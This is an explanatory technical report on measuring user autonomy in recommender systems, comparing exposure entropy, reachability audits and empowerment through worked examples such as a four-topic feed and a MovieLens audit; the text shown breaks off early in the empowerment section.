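# Measuring user autonomy and the narrowing of options in recommender systems

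## What a recommender controls, and what a measure of options has to capture

A recommender system is software that picks a few items to show a particular person from a stock too large for anyone to look through. The items may be films, songs, news articles, goods for sale, posts by strangers or possible partners. Amazon and later Netflix adopted such systems early, and Facebook, TikTok, YouTube, Spotify and Tinder now rely on them. Because few people look far beyond what they are shown, how the system picks items affects what they can find, watch, buy or do.

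Two complaints about the narrowing of options are easy to confuse. One is that the feed lacks variety and shows a person more and more of the same. The other is that the person lacks control and could not get anything else out of the feed even if they tried. Researchers can measure variety directly from a platform's logs. Control is harder to measure because it depends on what could have happened but did not. In *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, Varshney (2020) wrote that fairness, safety and privacy were acquiring standard mathematical measures while autonomy had hardly any.

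### From scores to a feed

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes the basic cycle. A model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely each user is to click, buy or watch each item, and gives the pair a score. The system shows the user the highest-scoring items in descending order and records how the user reacts. Those reactions become data for the next round of scoring.

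The cycle is easy to follow by hand in matrix factorisation, a scoring method that became dominant in the era of the Netflix Prize, a contest in predicting film ratings that opened in 2006. The model describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers. To get a score, it multiplies each of the user's numbers by the item's matching number and adds the products. Suppose there are only two numbers, one for comedy and one for drama. A user has the numbers (1, 0), a typical comedy also has (1, 0), and a typical drama has (0, 1). The comedy scores 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 and the drama scores 0, so the system shows comedies.

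Now the user finds a drama through the search box and rates it 4, but the model had predicted 0. *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability* (Curmei, Dean and Recht, 2021) gives the correction for this kind of model, which multiplies the item's numbers by the error and a step size, then adds the result to the user's numbers. With an error of 4 and a step size of 0.5, the user moves to (1, 2). Dramas now score 2 and comedies score 1, so the next recommendation is a drama. Real models use more numbers, typically 20 to 100, or neural networks that compute them from richer data, but they still represent users and items as points in a common space.

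Curmei and colleagues split a recommender into a scoring function, which scores the items, and a selection rule, which uses the scores to choose what to show. The simplest selection rule always shows the top-scoring item. Other rules choose partly at random, often so that the platform can learn how people react to low-scoring items. An "epsilon-greedy" rule shows the top item most of the time and otherwise draws at random from the rest. With 101 items and one round in ten set aside for exploring, the top item appears in nine rounds out of ten and each other item in one out of a thousand. A "soft-max" rule shows each item with probability proportional to e^(βs), where s is the item's score and β sets how strongly scores count. If one of two items scores 1 and the other 0, the higher-scoring item appears about 73% of the time at β = 1 and about 98% at β = 4.

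Social media feeds add more steps to this core. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026), a philosophical article about authenticity, describes four stages, following an account by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation cuts the remaining items, potentially millions, to about 500 that might interest the user. Ranking scores those, and re-ranking adjusts the list as a whole, for example to stop one creator from filling it.

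The same account gives a simplified ranking formula in which the platform decides how much users' likes and shares count. The formula multiplies the probability of a like by 1, of a comment by 3 and of a share by 10, adds 4 times the expected viewing time, and subtracts 6 times the probability that the account is fake, 7 times the probability of low-quality news and 10 times the probability of clickbait. A holiday photo and a political quarrel might have the same expected viewing time. If the photo has a 20% chance of a like, 2% of a comment and 1% of a share, these add 0.20 + 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.36 to its score. If the quarrel has chances of 5%, 5% and 4%, these add 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.40 = 0.60, so it ranks higher even though it is a quarter as likely to be liked. A 3% probability of clickbait would take 0.30 off the quarrel's score and drop it below the photo.

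On 20 January 2026, X's engineering team published the code for its feed. According to PPC Land, a trade publication on online marketing, the system mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts that a machine-learning model finds elsewhere on the platform, and ranks both by predicted engagement. These rules change. In an analysis of an earlier release, from when X was still called Twitter, the Knight First Amendment Institute noted that one file had already changed once. Any measurement of a feed therefore applies only to the rules in use when it was made.

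### Policy, actions, state and horizon

The *platform policy* is the rule the recommender uses to choose what to show a user, based on its records about that user. It includes the scoring, selection rule, weights and moderation.

The *action set* is everything a user can do that the recommender responds to, such as ratings, clicks, searches and settings. Interface design limits it. A site that lets people revise their old ratings gives them a larger action set than one that lets them react only to the next item shown. *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, a 2025 paper on controllable interfaces, separates users' explicit requests from needs the platform predicts from their behaviour patterns. Both belong in the action set, though they differ considerably in what the user intends. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute analysis, a "not interested" reaction carried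 a high weight in Twitter's formula, so users who made the effort to use it could influence what the system left out.

In Brown's example, a user skips video *x* and stays on video *y* for twelve seconds. They may like such videos, or *y* may have caught their eye even though they regard it as a waste of time, or their spouse may have started talking to them. The recommender receives the same signal in each case, and Brown doubts that such behaviour amounts to a decision. A large action set is therefore not necessarily a good sign, because it may include things people do without trying to bring anything about. The policy may also respond to facts outside the action set, such as a user's age or neighbourhood, which nobody can change from inside an app.

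*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives these notions a mathematical form. It considers a machine that assists one person, and a recommender fits this description. The *state*, s, is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. For a feed, that means the user's history and profile, the items in stock and the model's current numbers. At each step the person takes an action a, the machine takes an action b, and a new state s′ follows with probability P(s′ | s, a, b), the probability of s′ given s, a and b. A policy assigns probabilities to actions in each state.

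The *horizon* is the number of steps that a measurement covers, and it can change the result. Suppose a feed shows gardening videos only after two searches for them in a row. The user can then bring up a gardening video within two steps but not within one. The model of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues lets the person observe the state, whereas users of a commercial feed see neither their scores nor the weights. A calculation of what these users *could* do may therefore include sequences of actions that would never occur to them.

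### User, platform and chance

The expression P(s′ | s, a, b) includes the three sources of any outcome. The user contributes a, the platform contributes b, and chance accounts for whatever remains open once both have acted. Other people also affect outcomes, and De Pasquale and colleagues model content creators as a separate party who adapt to what the recommender promotes. For a single user, though, what creators have done so far is part of the state, and one can treat what they do next as chance.

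To work out how much the user's actions matter, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues average over the machine's actions, weighting each by its probability under the policy. This produces a table of the probability of each outcome for each user action. The table is convenient, but it no longer shows whether an outcome was due to the platform or to chance. If a request for jazz brings up an advertisement one time in five, the entry is the same whether the platform sells a fifth of its slots or a fault garbles a fifth of the requests. The difference matters to the user because a platform that sells a fifth of its slots could later decide to sell them all.

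A selection rule with some randomness will sometimes show users items that a strict ranking would place too low for them to see. Curmei and colleagues accept that this adds exploration, but point out that users cannot control it.

Users make some choices without the recommender. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) models feedback loops in which users sometimes choose for themselves from the items they know about. Users whose feed offers few options may still have others if they know where else to look.

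### Probabilities, bits and entropy

A *probability distribution* lists the possible outcomes and gives each a number, with the numbers adding up to 1. If 10 of the last 20 items in a feed were about sport, 5 about politics and 5 about music, an item drawn at random from them has a probability of 1/2 of being about sport, 1/4 of being about politics and 1/4 of being about music.

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one of eight equally likely topics takes three such questions, because each halves the number of remaining topics, so the answer carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits. More generally, an outcome of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so rarer outcomes carry more information.

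*Entropy* is the average number of bits per outcome, calculated by multiplying each outcome's bits by its probability and adding the results. For the feed with sport, politics and music, this gives 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 2 = 1.5 bits. Entropy is zero when the same topic always appears, and it reaches its maximum, log₂ n, when n topics appear equally often.

*Exposure diversity* is the variety of the options a user actually saw, and it is commonly measured with entropy. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, a 2026 simulation study, computes the entropy of the categories in each user's list and interprets a decline over time as concentration. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) includes another version, which pools all users' recommendations and measures how evenly they are spread over the items. The two versions can give opposite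 results. If four people each see only one topic, and each sees a different one, the entropy is 0 bits for each person but 2 bits for the pool.

Scaling is also a problem because the maximum entropy depends on the number of topics and the base of the logarithm. Many authors therefore divide by the maximum to get a figure between 0 and 1. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026), an audit of a mobile news app, divides by the logarithm of the number of categories that actually occur. A feed that has dropped two of its four topics and alternates evenly between the others then scores a perfect 1. Dividing by the logarithm of all four topics gives 0.5. Both figures are valid, but the second convention is better for anyone concerned about missing topics. A measure should also separate what people see from what they open. In Park's data, normalised entropy was 0.84 for recommended categories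 and 0.54 for clicked ones, though part of that gap arises simply because users click far fewer items than they receive.

### The four-topic feed

We can compare measures on equal terms by using an invented feed small enough to work through by hand. Each round, the user presses one of four buttons, A to D, and sees one item on one of four topics, also called A to D. The feed has no memory, so every round works the same way. The five designs of this feed differ only in the platform policy.

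| Design | Press A | Press B | Press C | Press D | Exposure entropy, buttons pressed equally often |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying | A | B | C | D | 2 bits |
| Random | any topic, equally likely | any topic, equally likely | any topic, equally likely | any topic, equally likely | 2 bits |
| Narrowed | A | B | B | B | 0.81 bits |
| Relabelled | B | C | D | A | 2 bits |
| Sponsored | A | B (4/5) or A (1/5) | C (4/5) or A (1/5) | D (4/5) or A (1/5) | 1.92 bits |

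Each topic appears a quarter of the time in the obeying, random and relabelled feeds, so their entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The narrowed feed shows A a quarter of the time and B the rest, so its entropy is 1/4 × 2 + 3/4 × 0.415 = 0.81 bits. The sponsored feed does as the user asks in four rounds out of five and otherwise shows A, as it would if A were a paid placement. Topic A appears whenever the user presses A, which is a quarter of all rounds, and in a fifth of the remaining three quarters, so its share is 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40. The other topics get 0.20 each, and the entropy is 0.40 × 1.32 + 3 × 0.20 × 2.32 = 1.92 bits.

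Exposure entropy detects the narrowed feed, where topics C and D have gone. But it gives the same score to the obeying feed, where the buttons determine the topic, and the random feed, where they have no effect. The relabelled feed also gets the maximum score, although a user who trusts the labels never sees the topic they asked for. A user who has worked out the shift can still get any topic by pressing the button before it. The sponsored feed loses only 0.08 bits, although it overrides the user in a fifth of all rounds.

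### Little variety, nothing lost

These scores assume that the user presses each button equally often, but most people want some topics more than others. Take a user who cares only for topic C and presses C every time. In the obeying feed they see C in every round, so the exposure entropy is 0 bits. It would be odd to say that this user has lost anything, since A, B and D are each one press away. The entropy is also 0 bits in the narrowed feed, which shows them only B, and in the relabelled feed, which shows them only D, although in both they never get the topic they want. The sponsored feed shows them C in four rounds out of five and A in the fifth, for 0.72 bits, and the random feed gives 2 bits. Across the obeying, sponsored and random feeds, this user's score rises as the platform takes away more of the choice.

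In this report, *option narrowing* means a fall in what a user could bring about. Detecting it requires comparing what the user's actions would lead to at two dates or under two policies; a log of what they saw is not enough. The distinction between what a user saw and what they could bring about closely resembles one in the work of the economist Amartya Sen. *Open, to What End?*, a 2026 paper on open search, explains that a *functioning* is something a person manages to do or be, while a *capability* is their ability to achieve it. The paper adds that the same resource gives different people different capabilities, as when a staircase gets some people to the next floor but not others. A search box is probably similar, since it is most useful to people who already know the name of what they are looking for.

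There is some evidence that users themselves distinguish between variety and options. In *Beyond Centralization*, a 2026 trial of a user-controlled recommender, participants clicked more often on ordinary personalised lists than on lists the system had diversified. They also changed their settings 248 times, and the paper concludes that diversity works best as an option users can switch on. Clicks are a weak guide to what people value, for the reasons Brown gives. Still, forcing variety on these users would have raised their exposure entropy against their apparent preference, while the switch gave them an option and left their feed unchanged until they used it.

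Researchers disagree about what to measure instead of variety. Curmei and colleagues use reachability, the highest probability of a given item being recommended that any allowed action can produce. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, a 2014 paper on artificial agents, measures empowerment, the largest possible causal flow from an agent's actions to what it later senses. A rival view is that influence matters only to the extent that it serves some purpose. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) therefore base their measures on the goals a person could attain. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect empowerment with goal attainment through goal revelation, the number of bits an observer learns from the course of events about which goal the person was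 pursuing.

Others doubt that a count of this kind captures autonomy. Varshney holds that autonomy requires both freedom from controlling influences and a capacity for intentional action, and would measure it with tests from psychology. Brown asks whether a feed serves the desires that its users endorse on reflection. A stricter count includes only guaranteed options, the outcomes that a user can secure whatever the platform does. The remaining options are platform-decided, meaning that they depend on the platform's choice, either alone or together with the user's action. A measure may credit these to the user, leave them out, or treat them as a loss.

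## Counting the recommendations a user could bring about

A film may be missing from someone's feed because they never showed any interest in it, or because nothing they could do would make it appear. An auditor can distinguish these cases by testing reachability, which means checking whether any action in the user's action set would make the system recommend the film. If none would, the user's tastes and habits cannot explain the film's absence.

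The main advantage of this approach is that it needs no forecast of what users will do. A simulation of a feed over several months depends on assumptions about how people react to what they see, so critics can dispute its results by disputing those assumptions. Dean, Rich and Recht (2019), in *Recommendations and User Agency*, instead studied what is possible, including which videos a person might never see even after drastically changing what they watch. The answer depends on the scoring model, the selection rule and the interface, all of which the platform controls. Its engineers can work out the answer before they release an update, when they have no data on how users respond to it.

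### The cheapest change that brings up an item

Dean and colleagues start from a user's rating history, r_u, and a target item, i. They state the reachability problem as follows:

minimise cost(r; r_u) over all r in M(r_u), subject to i being in π(r).

Here M(r_u) is the set of rating histories that the interface lets the user produce, π(r) is the list the system would recommend given history r, and the cost measures how far r differs from the user's current history. If no history in M(r_u) puts the item on the list, the item is unreachable. Otherwise, the solution is the smallest change to the user's history that puts it there.

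A user's *recourse* is the percentage of unseen items that they can reach, and the *difficulty* of recourse is the average effort needed to reach those items. *Availability* is the percentage of items that at least one user can reach. Availability can be much higher than any one user's recourse. If ten users can each reach a different tenth of the catalogue, availability is 100% while each user's recourse is about 10%.

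The paper considers two kinds of user action and measures the difficulty of each. In a *history edit*, the user changes ratings they have already given, and the difficulty is the distance between the old and new ratings. In a *reaction*, the user rates a batch of new items and leaves the old ratings unchanged. The new items have no earlier ratings to compare with, so the difficulty is the distance from the model's predicted ratings. Giving a 1 to a film with a predicted rating of 4, for example, has a difficulty of 3. This measure treats the prediction as the user's honest opinion, which Dean and colleagues concede may give the model too large a role.

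### Why some items can never come first

In matrix factorisation, geometry determines which items a user cannot reach. For example, five titles might each have two numbers, one for comedy and one for drama. A negative number means that the title appeals to people who dislike that genre.

| Title | Numbers | Score for user (1, 1) | Score for user (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 |
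| Drama | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Horror film | (−1, 0) | −1 | −2 |
| Game show | (0, −1) | −1 | −1 |
| Comedy-drama | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Suppose the system recommends only the top-scoring title. It recommends the comedy to every user whose first number is positive and larger than the size of the second, such as (2, 1) or (2, −1). Dean and colleagues call this set of users the comedy's *item-region*. The drama, the horror film and the game show have regions of their own, and together the four regions cover every possible user except those with exact ties. The comedy-drama has no region. Even user (1, 1), who likes comedy and drama equally, gets the comedy or the drama.

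The comedy-drama cannot outscore all the other titles because its numbers are a weighted average of three of theirs: 0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1) + 0.1 × (−1, 0) = (0.4, 0.4). Its score for any user is therefore the same weighted average of the scores of the comedy, the drama and the horror film, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. If the five titles are plotted as points, a rubber band stretched around them forms a diamond with the comedy-drama inside. The area within the band is the *convex hull*. Any title at a corner can win, because some user's numbers point outwards from that corner. In a top-1 system of this kind, the available items are exactly the corners. The weights must add up to 1, as they do in the paper's appendix. The definition in its main text also allows smaller sums, which would wrongly exclude a title that wins only among users who dislike everything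 else more.

A small change in its numbers can make the comedy-drama available. At (0.6, 0.6) it lies outside the diamond and scores 1.2 for user (1, 1). It then wins for every user whose numbers are both positive and neither more than 1.5 times the other. Even at its original position, the comedy-drama comes second for user (2, 1), so a system that recommends two titles would show it. Once that user has seen the comedy, the comedy-drama comes first among the remaining titles.

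Real models usually add a fixed bonus to items with high average ratings, but not to those with low ones. With a bonus of 0.3, the original comedy-drama would score 1.1 for user (1, 1) and rank first even though it lies inside the hull.

### How many ratings a user needs

An available item has a winning region, but a given user may be unable to reach it. Suppose a user has already rated an old comedy, whose numbers are (1, 0), and an old drama, whose numbers are (0, 1). They gave the drama a 2, and the site lets them change only the comedy rating, a. Dean and colleagues fit the user's numbers to the ratings by least squares, which here gives (a, 2). If a could take any value, the user could get the new comedy with a above 2, the drama with a between −2 and 2, and the horror film with a below −2. They could never get the game show, because it always scores −2 and the drama always scores 2.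 If ratings had to be between 1 and 5, they could not get the horror film either.

If the user could also change the drama rating, and both ratings could take any value, they could move to any point and reach every available title. A second changeable comedy rating would not help, because it would still move only the first number. The general formula is p = v₀ + Ba, where p is the user's position, v₀ is the effect of the fixed ratings, a lists the changeable ratings and B determines how each of them moves the user. To move in every direction of a model with d dimensions, a user needs at least d changeable ratings of items whose numbers are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. With fewer, they may still reach many items, but they are no longer guaranteed to reach every one.

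Dean and colleagues also prove an upper limit on difficulty, under some conditions on the items. This limit is the average distance from the user to the reachable items, multiplied by a factor that grows when the changeable ratings are for similar items. The limit tends to be higher for people with unusual tastes, who are far from most of the catalogue. The paper suggests that platforms consider the similarity between titles when choosing which ones to ask new users about, because a varied set gives those users more control later.

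### What the MovieLens audit found

Dean and colleagues trained models with 16 to 512 dimensions on MovieLens 10M, a public set of about 10 million ratings that 71,567 people gave to 10,681 films. An exact test is impractical for lists of several films, because the number of inequalities grows as the number of films raised to the length of the list. They instead used a shortcut, which gives an imaginary user the same numbers as a film and checks whether the film makes that user's list. A film that fails might still make the list for a user with different numbers, so the resulting percentages are lower bounds.

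For users with histories of under 100 films, the 16-dimensional model had about 60% availability. The 256- and 512-dimensional models had about 99%, even with the shortest lists. Films that failed the test had fewer ratings and lower average ratings than films that passed, although the two groups overlapped. This could become self-reinforcing, since a film the system never recommends will collect few new ratings. In a second audit, of artists on the music service LastFM, the small models had even fewer available items, and the link with popularity was less consistent.

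Schmidt and Hahn (2020) re-examined these models in *Collaborative Filtering under Model Uncertainty*, a student paper from the University of Tübingen, and found that they differed little in accuracy, with typical prediction errors within 0.02 of one another. A platform that chose among them by accuracy alone could easily pick one that left thousands of films without a proven route to any user. They also compared which items were available under each model and found that most pairs of models largely agreed. However, they focused on items in the smaller set of available items that were missing from the larger one, so a model with 60% availability and one with 99% can count as agreeing.

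The tests of individual users' recourse are rougher. They cover 100 random users and only the 1,000 most-rated films, and they let users give any rating between 0 and 5, including fractions. Dean and colleagues note that these choices overstate recourse. But the test again gives only a lower bound, which can understate recourse, so the trends are more informative than the levels. With history edits, recourse rose quickly with the length of a user's history and then levelled off. It levelled off earlier in small models, and large models eventually gave more recourse to users with long histories. With reactions to five new films, small models gave more recourse, because five ratings control a larger part of a 16-dimensional space than of a 512-dimensional one. Users with longer histories had slightly less recourse through reactions, because their fixed ratings limited how far new ones could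 change their recommendations.

Recourse was also slightly but consistently higher when the five films were chosen at random than when they had the highest predicted ratings. In a separate test with 20 new films, a random set made it easier to reach a given target. Top-predicted films tend to resemble one another, so rating them moves the user in fewer directions.

### Reachability as a probability

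A yes-or-no test does not suit systems that choose partly at random, since every item then has some chance of appearing. Curmei and colleagues therefore define the reachability of item i for user u as the greatest probability that any allowed action can give it:

ρ*(u, i) = max over a in A_u of P(the system recommends i after action a),

where A_u is the user's action set. In the earlier epsilon-greedy example, an item that the user can bring to the top has a reachability of 0.9, and any other item has 0.001.

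Under the soft-max rule, the answer depends on β, which sets how strongly scores affect the recommendation. Suppose the user in the five-title example can change both old ratings on a scale of 1 to 5. At β = 1, they can give the comedy at most a 91% chance of being recommended, and the comedy-drama at most 27%. At β = 10, the maximum is almost 100% for the comedy and 6% for the comedy-drama. Curmei and colleagues prove that as β grows, reachability tends to 1 for items that the user could bring to the top of a strict ranking and to 0 for the rest. Randomness gives the rest a chance but reduces the user's control over the items they could bring to the top.

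The calculation is manageable for matrix factorisation and some other models because each score changes linearly with each rating. The logarithm of the soft-max probability, βs_i − log Σ e^(βs_j), then has no separate lower peaks where a search could get stuck, so maximising it is a *convex program*, which standard software solves reliably. Each user-film pair took a little under a second with matrix factorisation. MovieLens 1M, the smaller film dataset in this study, has 6,040 users and 3,706 films, so computing all 22 million pairs one after another would take more than half a year. Curmei and colleagues sampled 176 users and 500 films for each user.

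*Lift* is the greatest probability of recommendation that a user can bring about for an item (its reachability), divided by the default probability, which applies if the user does nothing strategic. An item that goes from 1% to 20% has a lift of 20. *Discovery* is the share of target items that a user can push above a threshold probability, usually that of a uniformly random choice. *Availability* becomes an item's average reachability over users, so it no longer counts as full when only one user can reach the item.

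In the film experiments, more randomness raised average reachability, while less randomness gave more films with a chance above 5% and higher lift throughout. Curmei and colleagues interpret the higher lift as greater agency, but warn that at very large β it comes mostly from tiny default probabilities. An item whose probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand has a lift of 1,000, but the user will still hardly ever see it.

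Curmei and colleagues also compared matrix factorisation with a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts a rating from the user's ratings of similar items. The nearest-neighbour model had a lower average lift, especially when users could rate only the films next in line for recommendation. Those films resemble one another, so rating them does little to raise the chance that less similar films are recommended.

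For both models, films with high average ratings were much more available by default. The rank correlation between average rating and availability, which is 1 when the two orderings match perfectly, was 0.87 for matrix factorisation and 0.95 for the nearest-neighbour model. When users took the best possible action for each film, it fell to 0.57 for matrix factorisation but stayed at 0.94 for the nearest-neighbour model. (An appendix gives slightly lower figures for matrix factorisation, 0.83 and 0.50.) The paper concludes that popularity bias in the nearest-neighbour model will persist whatever users do. This conclusion is too strong, because the figures apply to users who rate the next ten recommendations. The appendix reports little or no correlation when users instead edit ten random ratings from their history, so a seemingly structural limit like this may disappear when a site lets users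 correct old ratings.

Best-case discovery was much higher than default discovery, so users could have gotten the system to recommend many films that it was otherwise unlikely to recommend. Films were somewhat more discoverable for people who had rated more of them, with correlations of 0.48 for default discovery and 0.53 for best-case discovery. For news topics, the default correlation was only 0.05.

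Curmei and colleagues also prove by construction that accuracy and reachability need not conflict. They give each item one extra number, chosen so that every item lies at the same distance from the origin, and set the matching number for every user to 0. In the five-title example, the extra number is 0 for the four corner titles and √(1 − 0.32) ≈ 0.82 for the comedy-drama. No predicted rating changes, because the extra number is multiplied by 0. But all five titles now lie on a sphere, so each one is a corner. A user who can move to (1, 1, 1) gives the comedy-drama a score of 1.62 and the comedy only 1.

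This applies only to a user who has at least d + 1 suitable ratings that can be changed to any value. The proof shows that a recommender can predict existing ratings accurately without putting any item out of reach. It is less useful as advice to a platform, because the user's extra number may no longer be 0 after the next ordinary rating. It would then affect later predictions even though nobody had fitted it to anyone's tastes.

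### Several rounds, closed systems and generated recommendations

Both studies cover a single round of user input and models that are simple by current standards. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) extends the measure to several rounds. In *future-k reachability*, the user rates what the system shows, receives a new recommendation that depends on that rating, and continues for k rounds. Even the best strategy is therefore limited to rating items that the platform selects. In *past-k reachability*, the auditor keeps the last k items that the user saw but changes their ratings, and calculates what the system would recommend now.

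One version concerns whether a user could have had a different feed, and the other whether they can change it now. If someone's feed is full of cat videos but would have been more varied had they rated past ones badly, Sharma and colleagues do not count its narrowness as a violation of agency. They do count it as a violation if the person now turns to dog videos and the feed stays the same. The judgement about the past seems too quick, since people often cannot tell at the time how their ratings will affect their feed.

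Their paper also defines *stability*, which concerns how much another person can change a user's recommendations by changing their own ratings. In tests on MovieLens 1M, five rounds gave users more reachability than one round but also let others affect their recommendations more. Matrix factorisation gave more reachability and less stability than a recurrent neural network, a model that processes each user's history in order.

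The paper's conclusions about randomness conflict. In its detailed results, lifts are in the thousands with little randomness (β = 5) and at most about 10 with more (β = 0.8), yet its conclusion states that randomness increases reachability. The earlier film experiments suggest an explanation, because randomness raised the average greatest probability in them but lowered lift. An audit that reports only one of these measures can therefore support either conclusion, depending on which one it reports.

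Outside auditors rarely have access to a platform's model. Sharma and colleagues propose a black-box method that changes the ratings slightly up and down, observes how the recommendation probability changes, and moves the ratings in the direction that increases that probability. The method achieved less reachability than one with full access, but more than the default. An auditor who uses it and finds no way to get an item recommended has therefore not proved that none exists. The auditor also needs test accounts, or some other way to see how the system responds to ratings that nobody has given.

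Newer recommenders built like language models can lose items in another way. Such a system gives each item a short code and generates codes piece by piece from the user's history. To save computing time, it keeps only the most promising beginnings at each step, a method called beam search, so it can't recommend an item once it has dropped the beginning of that item's code. *ReSID* (Zou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) measured this on data from Alibaba's international shopping business, using six-piece codes and keeping 20 beginnings at each step. Among items that users went on to choose, the search lost 90% of those rarely bought or viewed in the training data, compared with 59% of popular ones. It had already dropped 62.5% of the rare items after two pieces.

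Zou and colleagues also call this reachability, but they start from users' actual histories and do not search for the best possible action. Some of the 90% of rare items outside the range of their search might therefore be reachable in Dean and colleagues' sense, since a different history could have brought them up. Still, their figures show that an audit of the scores alone would miss losses that happen during the search. When the system accepted codes with up to three wrong pieces, the share of rare targets within range of the search rose from about 10% to 42%. Alibaba now uses a version of this approach, along with changes to the search, and reports that the share of recommendations going to less popular items rose by 4%.

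### Users acting together

An item that one user cannot reach alone may become reachable if others help. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) studies campaigns in which people deliberately like or comment on posts that they believe a platform suppresses. In the paper's model, the platform simplifies its table of ratings by keeping only the strongest patterns. If a minority's tastes form a weak pattern, the platform drops that pattern and recommends popular items to the minority instead.

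For example, suppose nine readers give a bestseller a 5 and a tenth gives a niche book a 5. This table of ratings has two patterns, whose strengths (the table's singular values) are 15 and 5. If the platform drops every pattern weaker than 6, it loses the tenth reader's taste. Now suppose that four of the nine also give the niche book a 4. The weaker pattern's strength rises to 7.2, so the platform keeps it and can recommend the niche book to the tenth reader. The four still get the bestseller, which they rate higher. But if all nine give the niche book a 4, the strength falls to 3.9, because the platform can no longer easily distinguish a liking for the niche book from a liking for the bestseller. Coordination can therefore backfire, and Fedorova and colleagues provide a method for choosing how strongly a group should raise its ratings.

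They also tested the idea on data from Goodreads, a book review site, with a recommender based on a small language model. They altered the histories of 80% of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books by adding one of ten niche books and up to seven earlier books by the same niche authors. Recommendations for the readers of those niche books improved significantly, and overall accuracy barely changed. This is evidence that the effect does not depend on matrix factorisation, though few real campaigns could recruit 80% of mainstream readers. Smaller efforts seem to be common. In a survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 had interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds.

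These campaigns work because users can affect one another's recommendations, which Sharma and colleagues count as instability and a threat to agency. A stability score alone cannot show whether readers are using that influence to help a neglected author or a group of fake accounts is using it to bury one.

### Scoring the four-topic feed

For the four-topic feed, the action set is the four buttons, and the default is a user who presses them equally often. Discovery is the share of topics whose probability the user can raise above 1/4.

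| Design | Greatest probability of A, B, C, D | Mean | Discovery | Lift of A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 100% | 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| Random | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0% | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Narrowed | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 4, 1.33, undefined, undefined |
| Relabelled | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 100% | 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| Sponsored | 1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.85 | 100% | 2.5, 4, 4, 4 |

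Unlike exposure entropy, reachability distinguishes the feed that responds to the user's choices from the random one. It also stays the same if the user only ever presses C. The original yes-or-no version of reachability would need a stricter condition here than "might appear", because any topic might appear in the random feed.

Lift gives an odd result for the sponsored feed. Topics B, C and D score 4, exactly as in the obeying feed, because the platform's override cuts both their greatest probability and their default by a fifth. Only A has a lower lift, even though the user can get it with certainty. Whether lift gives the right credit for an outcome that the platform partly decides is a separate dispute. Lift also depends on the user's habits through the default, which brings back the assumptions about behaviour that the measure initially avoided. If someone always presses C in the obeying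 feed, the default for C is 1, so its lift is only 1.

### Behaviour that nobody would adopt

The relabelled feed gets the maximum score because the calculation assumes that the user knows how the buttons work. Someone who trusts the labels will probably conclude that the feed has nothing on C. More generally, Curmei and colleagues acknowledge that their best case may require users to know the model's internal structure, so they call reachability a necessary but not sufficient condition.

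Even a well-informed user may not want to do what reaching an item requires. Suppose the user who can change only their rating of the old comedy loved it and gave it 5. To get the drama to the top of their recommendations, they have to misreport their taste by lowering that rating to 1, and the comedy then drops out of the recommendations. The audit still counts both titles as reachable because it checks each one separately. Reaching a more obscure item might require dozens of false ratings, in a combination that only an optimisation program would find.

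Dean and colleagues included a cost in their definition partly for this reason. Many of their results, however, show only whether a route exists. They warn that an audit whose costs do not match real behaviour could give "an appearance of fairness without substance". The distance between two sets of ratings is a crude guide to effort. Changing one rating by four points may take a few seconds if the site lists old ratings on one page, or be practically impossible if the user has to remember the film and search for it. Barrier-to-Exit, a related measure, concerns the effort users need to move their recommendations away from a category.

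This limit weakens good results much more than bad ones. If an exact calculation finds that no action in the full action set would bring up an item, then no realistic action would either. If it finds a route, whether users could realistically follow it depends largely on how long and strange it is. An audit could therefore report recourse at several levels of effort, such as one honest rating, five ratings or fifty edits, instead of a single percentage. Someone would still have to decide how much effort is reasonable, using evidence about what people actually do.

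## Counting a user's influence in bits

A reachability audit gives a separate probability for each item, so anyone comparing two versions of a feed has to decide how to combine thousands of probabilities. Empowerment is a single number for the whole feed. It measures, in bits, the largest influence a user's actions could have on what happens later. An auditor can calculate it from a table of what each action leads to, without listing what users want. This is a considerable advantage on a platform with millions of users, because nobody knows all their goals and those goals may change.

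Empowerment also excludes variety that the user did not cause. In a four-topic feed where every button shows A or B with equal probability, both topics have a reachability of 0.5, so discovery is 50%, the same as in the narrowed feed. But the user's choice of button has no effect on which topic appears, so empowerment is 0 bits.

### Actions as signals

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed the measure for animals and robots in *Empowerment* (2005). They observed that a bacterium has more options when there is more sugar around it, a chimpanzee when it has a higher social rank, and a person when they have more money in the bank, and they wanted a single quantity to cover these cases. Counting the available actions is too crude, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have different results on different occasions.

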